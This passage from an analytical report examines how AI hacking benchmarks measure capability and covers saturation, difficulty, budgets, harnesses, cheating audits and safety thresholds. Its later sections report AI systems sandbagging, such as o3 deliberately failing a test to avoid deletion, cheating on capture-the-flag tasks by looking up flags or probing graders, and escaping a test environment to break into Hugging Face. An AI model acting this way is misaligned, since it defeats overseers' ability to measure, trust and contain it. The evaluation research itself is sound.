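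The method fails if the old tasks have leaked. Suppose the older model would have solved only 27% of the old tasks without memorized answers. The two sets are then equally hard, and the newer model should solve 73% of either set. Testers would have mistaken the leak for a difference in difficulty. OpenAI ran Sol on both versions of ExploitBench, but the results couldn't distinguish between these explanations even if the scoring hadn't changed. To avoid this problem, testers would have to link the sets before the old one leaks, which means building the replacement before they need it.

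### Were public tests useless by late 2025?

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). By the last quarter of 2025, the company had concluded that these benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless".

Anthropic came close to agreeing with Slater when it wrote, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" (quoted in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*). Its complaint is narrower, since tracking the best models is only one of a test's uses.

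The published scores don't support the claim that every public test was saturated. Opus 4.6 solved about 66% of CyberGym's tasks in a single attempt, and the best agent in BountyBench's first results found only 12.5% of the flaws. Armadin's agents had additional training and help from human experts, so their scores are evidence of what a specialist company could achieve with a model. A test that such a company can beat may still separate the models that everyone else uses. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, which gives it a commercial reason to stress that the public tests are too easy for its agents.

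Public tests also became useful again, at least for a while. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes the previous generation of benchmarks as saturated but says that these two allow measurement to continue. ExploitBench remained useful for about four months. ExploitGym has lasted longer, since even Astra solved fewer than half of its tasks. Slater was too pessimistic about the tests that existed in late 2025, but he was right about how quickly the best models would exhaust them.

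He also objected that existing tests measure "bare bones fundamentals" and are far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Harder tasks would not necessarily answer this objection, because a harder task isn't always more like a real attack.

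## What changes when a test is made harder or easier?

A test can be made harder in different ways. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses three. Its basic tasks each involve one known flaw in a web application on a single machine. The harder tasks add other machines, some of them harmless, require the model to take over one machine to reach the next, or put a firewall in front of the flawed application. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on ten newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and the table shows the scores of two of them.

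| Model | Single flaw | Several machines | Chain of machines | Behind a firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 35% | 26% | 13% | 0% | 19% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33% | 15% |

Qwen3-max and MiniMax-M2.1 tie on tasks with a single flaw. Qwen3-max does better on chains of several machines, and MiniMax-M2.1 does better against a firewall, though its 33% there is one success in three tasks. Qwen3-max leads overall because the benchmark gives chains a weight of 30% and firewalls 20%. Swapping those weights would put MiniMax-M2.1 ahead, by about 18% to 17%. Anyone requesting a "hard mode" benchmark therefore has to specify which ability the added difficulty should test.

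### Withholding information about the flaw

The less a model knows about a flaw, the more searching it has to do. BountyBench has four levels of information. The lowest is its detection task. The second level gives the model the general type of weakness, the third adds the title of the bounty report, and the highest, the exploitation task, provides the whole report. Zhang and colleagues found that their eight agents succeeded on 0–12.5% of the flaws at the lowest level and 32.5–67.5% at the highest.

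The ranking of the agents also changed. With the whole report, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, exploiting 27 of the 40 flaws, but it found only two without it. OpenAI's Codex running o3 found the most flaws without the report, five, but ranked fourth with it, exploiting 19. An agent using GPT-4.1 exploited 22 with the report and found none without it. The detection counts are too small to rank the agents reliably, but an agent's skill at exploiting flaws was a poor guide to its skill at finding them.

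Zhang and colleagues plan to give agents less information as agents improve, which would keep the benchmark useful for comparing new ones. Many of the first agents tied near zero at the levels with less information, but those levels will separate agents better once most agents succeed with the whole report. However, if a trend line switched from one level to another, its early scores would measure the threat from known flaws and its later scores would measure the ability to find new ones.

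The information given to a model is also hard to vary by itself. In BountyBench, a model that gets the whole report also gets a script that checks for one specified result, so it knows exactly what it has to achieve. With internet access, a model can also look up information the test meant to withhold. The title of one bounty report included the flaw's public identifier, which Claude Code used to fetch the official description from the web. The grader counted that run as a success.

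Changing the information agents receive can alter what a test measures while barely changing the score. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit 40 serious flaws in web applications, either with or without a description of the flaw. In Yan's summary of its first results, the highest success rates were 12.5% with the description and 10% without it, a difference of one task. The reasons for failure changed much more, with too little exploration accounting for 67.5–80% of failures without the description but 37.5–55% with it. The description did part of the searching for the agents, which mostly used GPT-4o, and a larger share of their failures then had other causes.

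Similar scores can also come from quite different test conditions. Liu, Dai and colleagues report that giving GPT-5.5 full details of the weaknesses in AgentCyberRange's web tasks raised its success rate from 16.1% to 33.0%. With the least information, it solved 28.2% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, so two extra attempts raised its score almost as much as the details did.

Different kinds of information help in different ways. ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the flaw but withholds the patch, while ExploitBench does the reverse. A patch shows where the fault is, and a triggering input shows how to reach it, so neither setting is simply harder than the other. Anthropic built another version for Firefox's JavaScript engine, in which the model gets the patch but neither a public description of the flaw nor the maintainers' own test, which might have shown how to trigger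 it. This resembles the situation of an attacker who studies a newly published fix and tries to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

### Switching defences on

Most software runs with protections that make its flaws harder to exploit, such as placing code and data at random positions in memory. Wang and colleagues switched these protections off for ExploitGym's main results, then switched them on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

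| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models no longer solved any tasks with the protections in place. Mythos Preview had solved 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 without the protections, and 2.1 times as many with them. The effect varied by domain. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 11%, but GPT-5.5 kept a larger share of its kernel exploits, 36% to 25%. Each domain has its own protections, and the models seem to differ in which ones they can overcome.

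These figures probably overstate how much the protections help. A model that solves a task on half its attempts would fail half of its second tries even without the protections. The models also did not retry tasks they had failed the first time, so the totals with protections on are minimums.

Adding defences also tests whether a model can change its approach. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) measures whether an agent can keep access to a machine it has already broken into. On the same 128 tasks, turning on built-in security controls lowered each agent's success rate by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, leaving rates of 5.5% to 13.3%. The agents mostly repeated blocked commands with small changes instead of trying something else. An agent that knows many techniques could therefore score well with the controls off but fail with them on.

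The most striking result on defences is now out of date. In October 2025, Liu, Huang and colleagues reported that all seven models they tested scored zero behind web firewalls, even with five attempts at each of three tasks. They concluded that current models had not crossed a "safety red line". In the February 2026 rerun, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1 each solved one of the three tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues still write that no model succeeded, but the overall scores in their table add up only if those successes are counted, so the sentence is probably left over from the earlier results. A survey by He and colleagues of papers up to June 2026 still summarises PACEbench by the earlier zero scores.

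A test can be made harder by adding a defender that responds to attacks, unlike firewalls and memory protections, which follow fixed rules. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI agents that repaired machines, watched for intruders and reacted to them. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacking agent captured every flag with no defender and none against the most effective defence. The defenders may have fixed some of the flaws before the attacker reached them.

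Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks for training. They argue that a test with both an attacker and a defender will stay difficult because both sides improve as AI does. That seems plausible, but it means the test has no fixed scale. On one simulated company network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines when there was no defender. A defender using Claude Opus 4.6 cut that to about six, while one using a smaller model made no difference. If an attacker scored 50% in two different years, the result would show that the balance between attack and defense had not changed, but not whether attackers had become more capable.

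### Lengthening the chain of steps

A longer chain of steps requires a model to keep track of what it has learned and use each success to reach the next target. But the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, because a test's builders decide what counts as a step, and one hard step can matter more than 25 easy ones. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and the one called Cooling Tower has seven. Models still completed The Last Ones first, and the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on it more often, so there is no sign that the shorter range is easier.

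Length also matters more when the budget is small. In the PACEbench rerun, no model completed the longest chain, which joins three known flaws across two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took over the first machine but could not use it to reach the next. Liu, Yu and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind were beyond current models, but the agents were limited to 150 actions per attempt. Two months later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded on The Last Ones, which allowed 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was a stronger model, so the budget doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, adding steps without raising the budget tests a model's efficiency as well as its planning.

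Adding machines to a network can make a test harder without adding steps to the attack. When PACEbench adds harmless machines, the model must work out which machine to attack. In the original experiments, several models exploited a particular flaw when its machine was the only target, but none did when the machine was one of several. A model that is poor at choosing targets could still be dangerous if a person chose them.

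### Requiring an unpublished flaw

When a test requires a model to find a flaw that nobody has published, the model can't get help from patches, descriptions or memory, but the task may have no solution. *CatastropheBench*, released in July 2026 by the security company ZeroPath, sets this task for seven programs that much of the internet relies on, including the web server nginx, the database PostgreSQL and the browser Firefox.

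The model receives the program's source code and exact version, but no internet access and no hint that a flaw exists. It must make the target run a program that outputs a fresh secret. A crash or a convincing report receives no credit. For full credit, the same exploit must also work on a second build of the software that the model has never seen.

ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each scored zero on all 19 of their runs. The 19 targets were the current versions of seven programs and the 2010 and 2015 versions of six of them, so each model apparently had one run per target.

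This is an extreme *floor effect*, the opposite of saturation, in which a test is so hard that models of different ability all score at or near zero. The logistic model shows how this can hide a difference in ability. Suppose that a is 1 and that two AI models have abilities five and seven units below the tasks' difficulty. The stronger succeeds on about 0.7% of tasks and the weaker on about 0.1%. On a test of 19 tasks, even the stronger model would score zero about 88% of the time.

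A zero is reassuring if it means that models can't break into software like this. There are several other possible explanations:

- The current versions may contain no flaw that gives this much control. Valentine (2026), in *Introducing CatastropheBench*, acknowledges this.
- The model may have refused, as Claude Opus 5 did in ten of its 19 runs.
- The model may have needed more time, better tools or more attempts.
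- The number of runs may have been too small. If GPT-5.6 had a 30% chance of success on each of the seven current targets, it would still fail on all of them about 8% of the time.

The test could also be broken. ZeroPath checked this with two simple, deliberately vulnerable programs and confirmed that the grader could record a success. But programs this simple can't show whether the test would detect a model of intermediate ability.

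*CatastropheBench* (Lunetta, Karger and Valentine, 2026) calls the old versions positive controls, meant to prove that the test could register a real success. No model succeeded on them either, so they did not prove this. Their flaws have been public for years, so a lack of flaws is a much less likely explanation for those zeros. The same article describes a better control, a recent version of the website software WordPress with a genuine flaw too new to be in the models' training data. ZeroPath's account of the first run gives no result for it.

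Partial credit, like that given by ExploitBench's levels, can reduce a floor effect, but CatastropheBench has a different purpose. Valentine calls it a tripwire, meant to stay at zero until a model does something alarming, so it doesn't have to rank models. A confirmed success would be strong evidence of danger, because nobody could have given the model the answer. A zero is only weak evidence of safety, and it goes out of date quickly. The first run, for example, took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which found and exploited a zero-day in a widely used database system when Irregular tested it.

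### Dropping or replacing tasks

Test makers can also change a suite's difficulty without altering any task, by changing the mix of easy and hard tasks. For example, the makers of a hypothetical suite with 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones might remove 30 typical easy tasks, perhaps because they think those tasks are no longer very informative.

| Model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Old suite (60 easy, 40 hard) | New suite (30 easy, 40 hard) |
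|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 61% | 46% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 60% | 51% |

A leads on the old suite and B leads on the new one, though neither model has changed. If w is the share of easy tasks, each model's score is:

score = w × (success on easy tasks) + (1 − w) × (success on hard tasks)

Model A scores 15 points higher than model B on easy tasks, and B scores 20 points higher than A on hard ones. If w is the share of easy tasks in the suite, A leads only when 15w > 20(1 − w), or when w is above about 57%. Easy tasks make up 60% of the old suite, so removing just seven of them would put B ahead.

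Which model is more dangerous depends on which attacks people fear. A is more reliable against weak targets, of which there may be many, and B is more likely to defeat a strong one. The overall score does not show this difference in either version of the suite.

The change also affects any threshold based on the score. Suppose a developer has decided to strengthen safeguards for any model that scores 60% on the old suite. Both models reach that score on the old suite, but neither does on the new one. If the developer keeps the threshold at 60%, a model must now be much more capable to reach it. A model with A's success rate on easy tasks needs to solve only 7.5% of the hard tasks to score 60% on the old suite, but about 34% of them on the new suite.

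Lowering the mark doesn't fully solve the problem, because no single conversion works for both models. The change to the test reduces A's score by about 15 points and B's by about 9. If the new mark were 50%, B would reach it and A would not, although both reached the old one.

ExploitGym's results show that a real benchmark can be just as sensitive to its mix of tasks. With protections off, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 157 tasks to 120. Without the 520 tasks on ordinary programs, it would lead by 50 to 49. V8 and the kernel are generally the harder domains, so a test limited to them could reasonably be called harder, but it would make the two models look almost equal.

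Replacing easy tasks with ones that people find harder may add less difficulty than expected. For each task with a single flaw, PACEbench reports the share of human practitioners who exploited it, which ranges from 30% to 86%. Fewer models succeeded on the flaws that people found harder, but Liu, Huang and colleagues note that agents solved some of them.

### Linking the old and new versions

If a new version only drops tasks, test makers can easily compare it with the old one by rescoring the earlier models on the remaining tasks, as long as they kept the result for each task. In the invented example, rescoring would give A 46% and B 51% on the 70 remaining tasks.

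Adding new tasks to a test makes it harder to compare new models with earlier ones, because the earlier models have never attempted those tasks. The logistic model estimates difficulty and ability on a scale with no natural zero, so each version of the test produces its own scale. Tasks that appear in both versions can link the two scales. Suppose these shared tasks have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. If the units are the same size, adding 1.5 to every figure on the new scale converts it to the old one, so a model with an ability of 2.0 on the new scale has an ability of 3.5 on the old. A pass mark expressed as an ability on the linked scale, instead of a percentage of tasks, could in principle still apply after the test changes.

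This works only if the shared tasks have stayed equally difficult. If their solutions have leaked, newer models will find them easier. Their average difficulty might appear as −1.5 instead of −0.5 on the new scale, so the conversion would add 2.5 instead of 1.5 and make every newer model look one unit more able than it is. A larger token budget or a better harness can cause a similar error, because newer models face the same tasks under easier conditions. The shared tasks must also be ones that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail, or they can't be used to align the new scale with the old one.

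Two tests that share no tasks can be compared only by running the same models on both. AISI has done this with seven models on an existing range and a new one, in 122 runs altogether. That averages about nine runs per model on each range, enough for only a rough comparison.

Neither kind of link works well if the new version tests a different ability. ExploitGym offers a useful check because it tests the same flaws with and without protections. If the protections added a fixed amount of difficulty and *a* were the same for every task, they would divide every model's odds of success by about the same factor. On V8, they divided Mythos Preview's odds by about 2.6 and GPT-5.5's by about 10. On the kernel, the factors were about 4.2 for Mythos Preview and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These figures are rough, since two of them depend on only three remaining successes and the models retried only the tasks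 they had solved before. Even so, a conversion based on Mythos Preview's V8 results would badly overestimate how well GPT-5.5 does with the protections on.

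## How can a score overstate or understate ability?

Even with the same tasks and defences, a score can misstate a model's ability. It is too low if the model stops, or the testers stop it, before it has shown its full ability. It is too high if the model passes without using the skill the testers wanted to measure. Many low scores come from too little *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability.

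### Small token budgets

AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower with different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI observed no plateau. Getting this gain takes no special technical skill. The 59% appears to be a relative increase. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6 steps, close to the average of 16 that AISI later published for 100 million.

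Although performance had not plateaued, a slightly larger budget would not necessarily have let Opus 4.6 finish. Each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps. At 5.8 steps per tenfold increase, Opus 4.6 would have needed nearly 70 billion tokens to complete the range, assuming the trend continued. Mythos Preview completed it within 100 million tokens, but according to AISI, no model did so with fewer than 30 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions.

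Later results show that some models do level off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, treat a model as having levelled off when its score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still doing so at 100 million. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

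Large token budgets matter more for recent models. Until about November 2025, many models soon got stuck, and extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, reports that newer models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most attackers could afford that, so a score at a few million tokens reflects a limit that the testers chose and most attackers would not face. Testers pay much more in total because they have to repeat many tasks several times.

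AISI keeps a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for its main time-horizon trend so that results stay comparable. This is reasonable for tracking progress but makes the trend a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

Some models gain little from a larger token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that budget does affect Cybench scores, but far from uniformly. Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that the limit caused a failure. To find out whether it did, testers have to plot success rate against budget and see whether the curve is still rising at the limit.

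### One attempt or thirty

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once is 65% in 10 attempts and 96% in 30. The number of attempts has varied this much between published evaluations. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 10 attempts in the British and American institutes' report on OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

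Researchers usually report the chance of at least one success in k attempts as *pass@k*. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. For a model that succeeds in 2 of 12 attempts, pass@1 is 17% and pass@5 is 68%. Researchers then average the estimates over all the tasks.

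Extra attempts usually help less than an average success rate suggests, because some tasks are far harder than others. On AgentCyberRange's range tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 31.7% of its attempts on average and solved 43.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. It would have solved 68% if its chance of success had been the same on every task, but it tended to succeed repeatedly on the same ones.

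The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can retry as often as they like. On a live network, a failed login may lock an account or alert a defender, so Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt where the attacker can't reset the target. A score based on one attempt may therefore understate the danger to widely used software, while the best of 30 attempts may overstate the danger to a well-monitored company.

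### Weak harnesses and refusals

An early example of a misleadingly low score comes from Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), which included tests of whether models could find and exploit flaws in small, artificial programs. The models did badly, and the paper concluded that these models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, raised the top score on one group of tests from 5% to 100%.

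The original test had required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand gave the models room to reason, suitable tools and several attempts. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo show how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the extra attempts:

| Conditions | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2% | 12% | 20% |
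| New harness | 71% | 100% | 100% |

The harness made most of the difference. Twenty attempts under the original conditions achieved much less than one attempt with the new harness.

On a second group of tests, the top score rose from 24% to 76% with better tools, so the original score had understated what models could do. But the 76% overstated their skill at the intended task, because some of the programs had an easier, unintended solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 55%. They also thought that models still needed to improve substantially before they could help much with security researchers' daily work.

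Developers still publish results from harnesses they haven't adapted to hacking. In November 2026, the developer Reflection reported results on 50 of Irregular's tasks. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it used its own general harness, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity. A low score in those conditions would be weak evidence that the model could not do better with a specialised harness.

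An attacker may also be able to improve the model itself. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei and colleagues tried several simple ways to improve an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model anyone can download. With less than $36 of computing and no help from people or a stronger model, they raised its success rate on puzzles from a high-school competition by more than 40% relative to its starting point. A 40% relative gain would take a score from 50% to 70%, for example.

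The model was fairly weak and the puzzles were easy, so a stronger model might gain much less on harder tasks. But the experiment shows that testing a downloadable model only as released can miss improvements that almost anyone could afford to make.

Refusals also lower scores. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the tasks and solves half of the others. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the testers leave them out. Its true success rate could be from 40% to 60%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have solved. Leaving out refusals assumes that the refused tasks are as hard as the rest, but a model may be most likely to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous. When refusals are common, as they were for Claude Opus 5 on CatastropheBench, the range is too wide to be useful.

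### Models that recognise a test

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Developers add stronger safeguards when they find evidence of dangerous abilities, so a model that recognised a test could avoid restrictions by scoring low.

O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. They gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test containing a hidden note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set. This shows that a model can underperform on purpose when it has an obvious reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests, which contain no such note.

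There is much more evidence that models recognise tests than that they deliberately fail them. O'Brien reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Counting how often a model says it is being tested is therefore a poor way to measure how often it recognises a test.

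Asking the model directly has a different weakness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test during the original task. Even if it did, that might not have changed its behaviour.

Many hacking tests are easy to recognise as tests, because few real computer systems contain a hidden flag for an intruder to find. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that this recognition matters less if the model would have the same thoughts when given the same tasks in real use. That argument applies to a student who asks a model for help with a practice puzzle, but not to a criminal attacking a company, whose requests may look nothing like a test.

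The evidence that models deliberately score low on hacking tests, known as sandbagging, is weak. The clearest example comes from chemistry, and the records of cyber tests more often show models breaking the rules to pass. This suggests sandbagging isn't common in cyber tests, but any particular model could still be doing it, since a model that sandbagged well would look like one that lacked the skill. Detecting it may also be getting harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

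### Passing without solving

The most detailed study of overstated scores on hacking tests is *Every Model Cheats*, from the security company Dreadnode (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. Each model attempted each puzzle once with each of three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 traces (records of runs). Every run used the same harness, which included web search tools, and had a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

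The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard instructions told models to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the severe ones listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The researchers counted a model as cheating if it searched for a published solution or looked for the flag in the test's own software, but not if it searched for general techniques.

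An AI judge read every trace, and a program searched for signs of cheating that the judge had missed. The judge then reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled any that remained. The researchers excluded 23 traces of Grok 4.20 under the standard instruction because the model had mostly stopped without trying. The table shows the results for the other 1,495 traces.

| Instructions | Passed | Solved without cheating | Tried to cheat | Passes involving cheating |
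|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |

Under the baseline instructions, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved nothing. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to cheat.

Kouremetis and colleagues call the share of puzzles that a model passes without cheating its *solve rate* and treat it as the measure of genuine ability. By that measure, cheating inflated the average baseline score by 15 percentage points. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two without cheating, so its score was five times its solve rate.

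However, the baseline solve rate underestimates ability, because a model that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles under the baseline instructions, but only eight of them without cheating. Under the standard instruction, it solved 20 without cheating at all.

The averages show the same effect. For the 21 models with valid runs under both conditions, the baseline pass rate was 42.4% and the solve rate was 26.9%. The standard instruction raised the solve rate to 36.0%. If 36.0% is closer to the models' true ability, cheating had overstated their average ability by about six points rather than 15. Removing cheated passes from a score can therefore turn an overstatement into an understatement, so it is better to prevent the cheating and rerun the test.

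The instructions also affect rankings. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 15 puzzles to 8 on baseline solves, but Opus 4.8 led by 20 to 17 under the standard instruction. The researchers estimate that chance could change a model's result by about four puzzles between runs, so Opus 4.8's lead may not be real. GPT-5.5's lead probably reflects how often Opus 4.8 cheated.

Instructions alone did not stop the cheating. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe instruction. Traces with a forbidden web search fell from 161 to 25 between the baseline and severe conditions, but traces in which a model probed the test's own software rose from 15 to 20.

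A separate, stricter audit, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, looked for evidence of a real exploit behind each flag recovered in 1,435 attempts by six models on puzzles from four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, 62–87% of the recovered flags had such evidence, and Cybench had the lowest share. Requiring the evidence lowered every model's score by 17.4–22.6% and changed the ranking. Not all the flags without it came from cheating. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine from training.

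### Why did an earlier audit find so little cheating?

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. This figure is not directly comparable with Dreadnode's 37.1%, which is a share of successful runs rather than all runs. As a share of all baseline runs, Dreadnode's figure is 78 of 506, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's.

Part of the remaining gap comes from what each team counted. Hamin and Edelman counted successes that were due to cheating and called their figure a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with signs of cheating, even if a search for the solution found nothing useful. They cite another audit with a stricter standard than theirs, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

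The models' tools probably mattered too. Dreadnode supplied ready-made web search, while the cheating models in CAISI's logs used coding tools to search the internet. In the CTFusion experiments, adding web search raised an agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from public solutions. Many of Dreadnode's models were also newer than CAISI's report, though Dreadnode found no link between ability and cheating.

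Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have reduced it in other evaluations. This doesn't explain CAISI's Cybench result well, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its instructions had not told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. Nobody has published a test of the same models under both setups, so how much each cause matters is unknown.

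The rate was higher than 0.3% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where 4.8% of logs showed a success due to cheating. Models had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the assigned flaw. These successes counted because the grader accepted a result that didn't require the intended skill, not because the models had web access.

AISI's results fall between those of CAISI and Dreadnode. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Because AISI's tasks have explicit rules, these rates are most comparable to the 18.6% and 8.5% that Dreadnode found when models were told not to cheat.

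These figures count attempts, and an attempt raises a score only if it succeeds and nobody catches it. AISI staff read the records before publishing results and say that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results they report. Asking the models would not be enough, because when AISI asked them about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half of the time. They also often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning.

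Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published reports of seven developers and found that four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) had evaluated cyber ability. None of the four reported checking those results for cheating, so readers can't tell how much of a score came from solving the tasks. The scores aren't necessarily inflated, since a developer may have blocked internet access or checked for cheating without saying so.

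Blocking the internet prevents many shortcuts but can also make a score too low. In CAISI's tests, models most often used the internet to install software, and they sometimes consulted documentation, as a human would. CAISI now allows software installation and access to approved sites in its cyber tests, but runs coding tests offline.

### When the test environment fails

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were trying to obtain solutions to the test.

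A stolen solution would invalidate an ExploitGym score because it wouldn't show that the model could exploit the assigned flaw. The break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, but the benchmark had no way to count it. A score can therefore overstate a model's skill at the assigned task while missing a more serious ability.

With a model's safeguards off, testers can't rely on it to stay within the rules. They need isolation strong enough to contain the model and monitoring that can stop a run in progress. A good record on earlier tests isn't a substitute for either. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents opportunities to cheat, warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take those particular opportunities.

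## How do test results become safety decisions?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though its test scores may overstate or understate its abilities. Many have published policies that set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards. The developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous without stronger safeguards and tests each new model for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer holds it back until those safeguards are ready, and can then release it.

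The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compares capability thresholds with three alternatives in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. A limit on risk, such as the likelihood of a certain amount of damage, addresses the real concern, but nobody can estimate that risk reliably. A developer can also describe a particular disaster and judge how far the model would help someone cause it, though realistic scenarios are hard to define and test. Capability thresholds are the most common choice because abilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than computing power.

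### What the thresholds require

The table paraphrases three developers' cyber thresholds as the Forum recorded them in January 2026. OpenAI still used the same definition of Critical in September. A *hardened* system is one its owner has configured to resist attack.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
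| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
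| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

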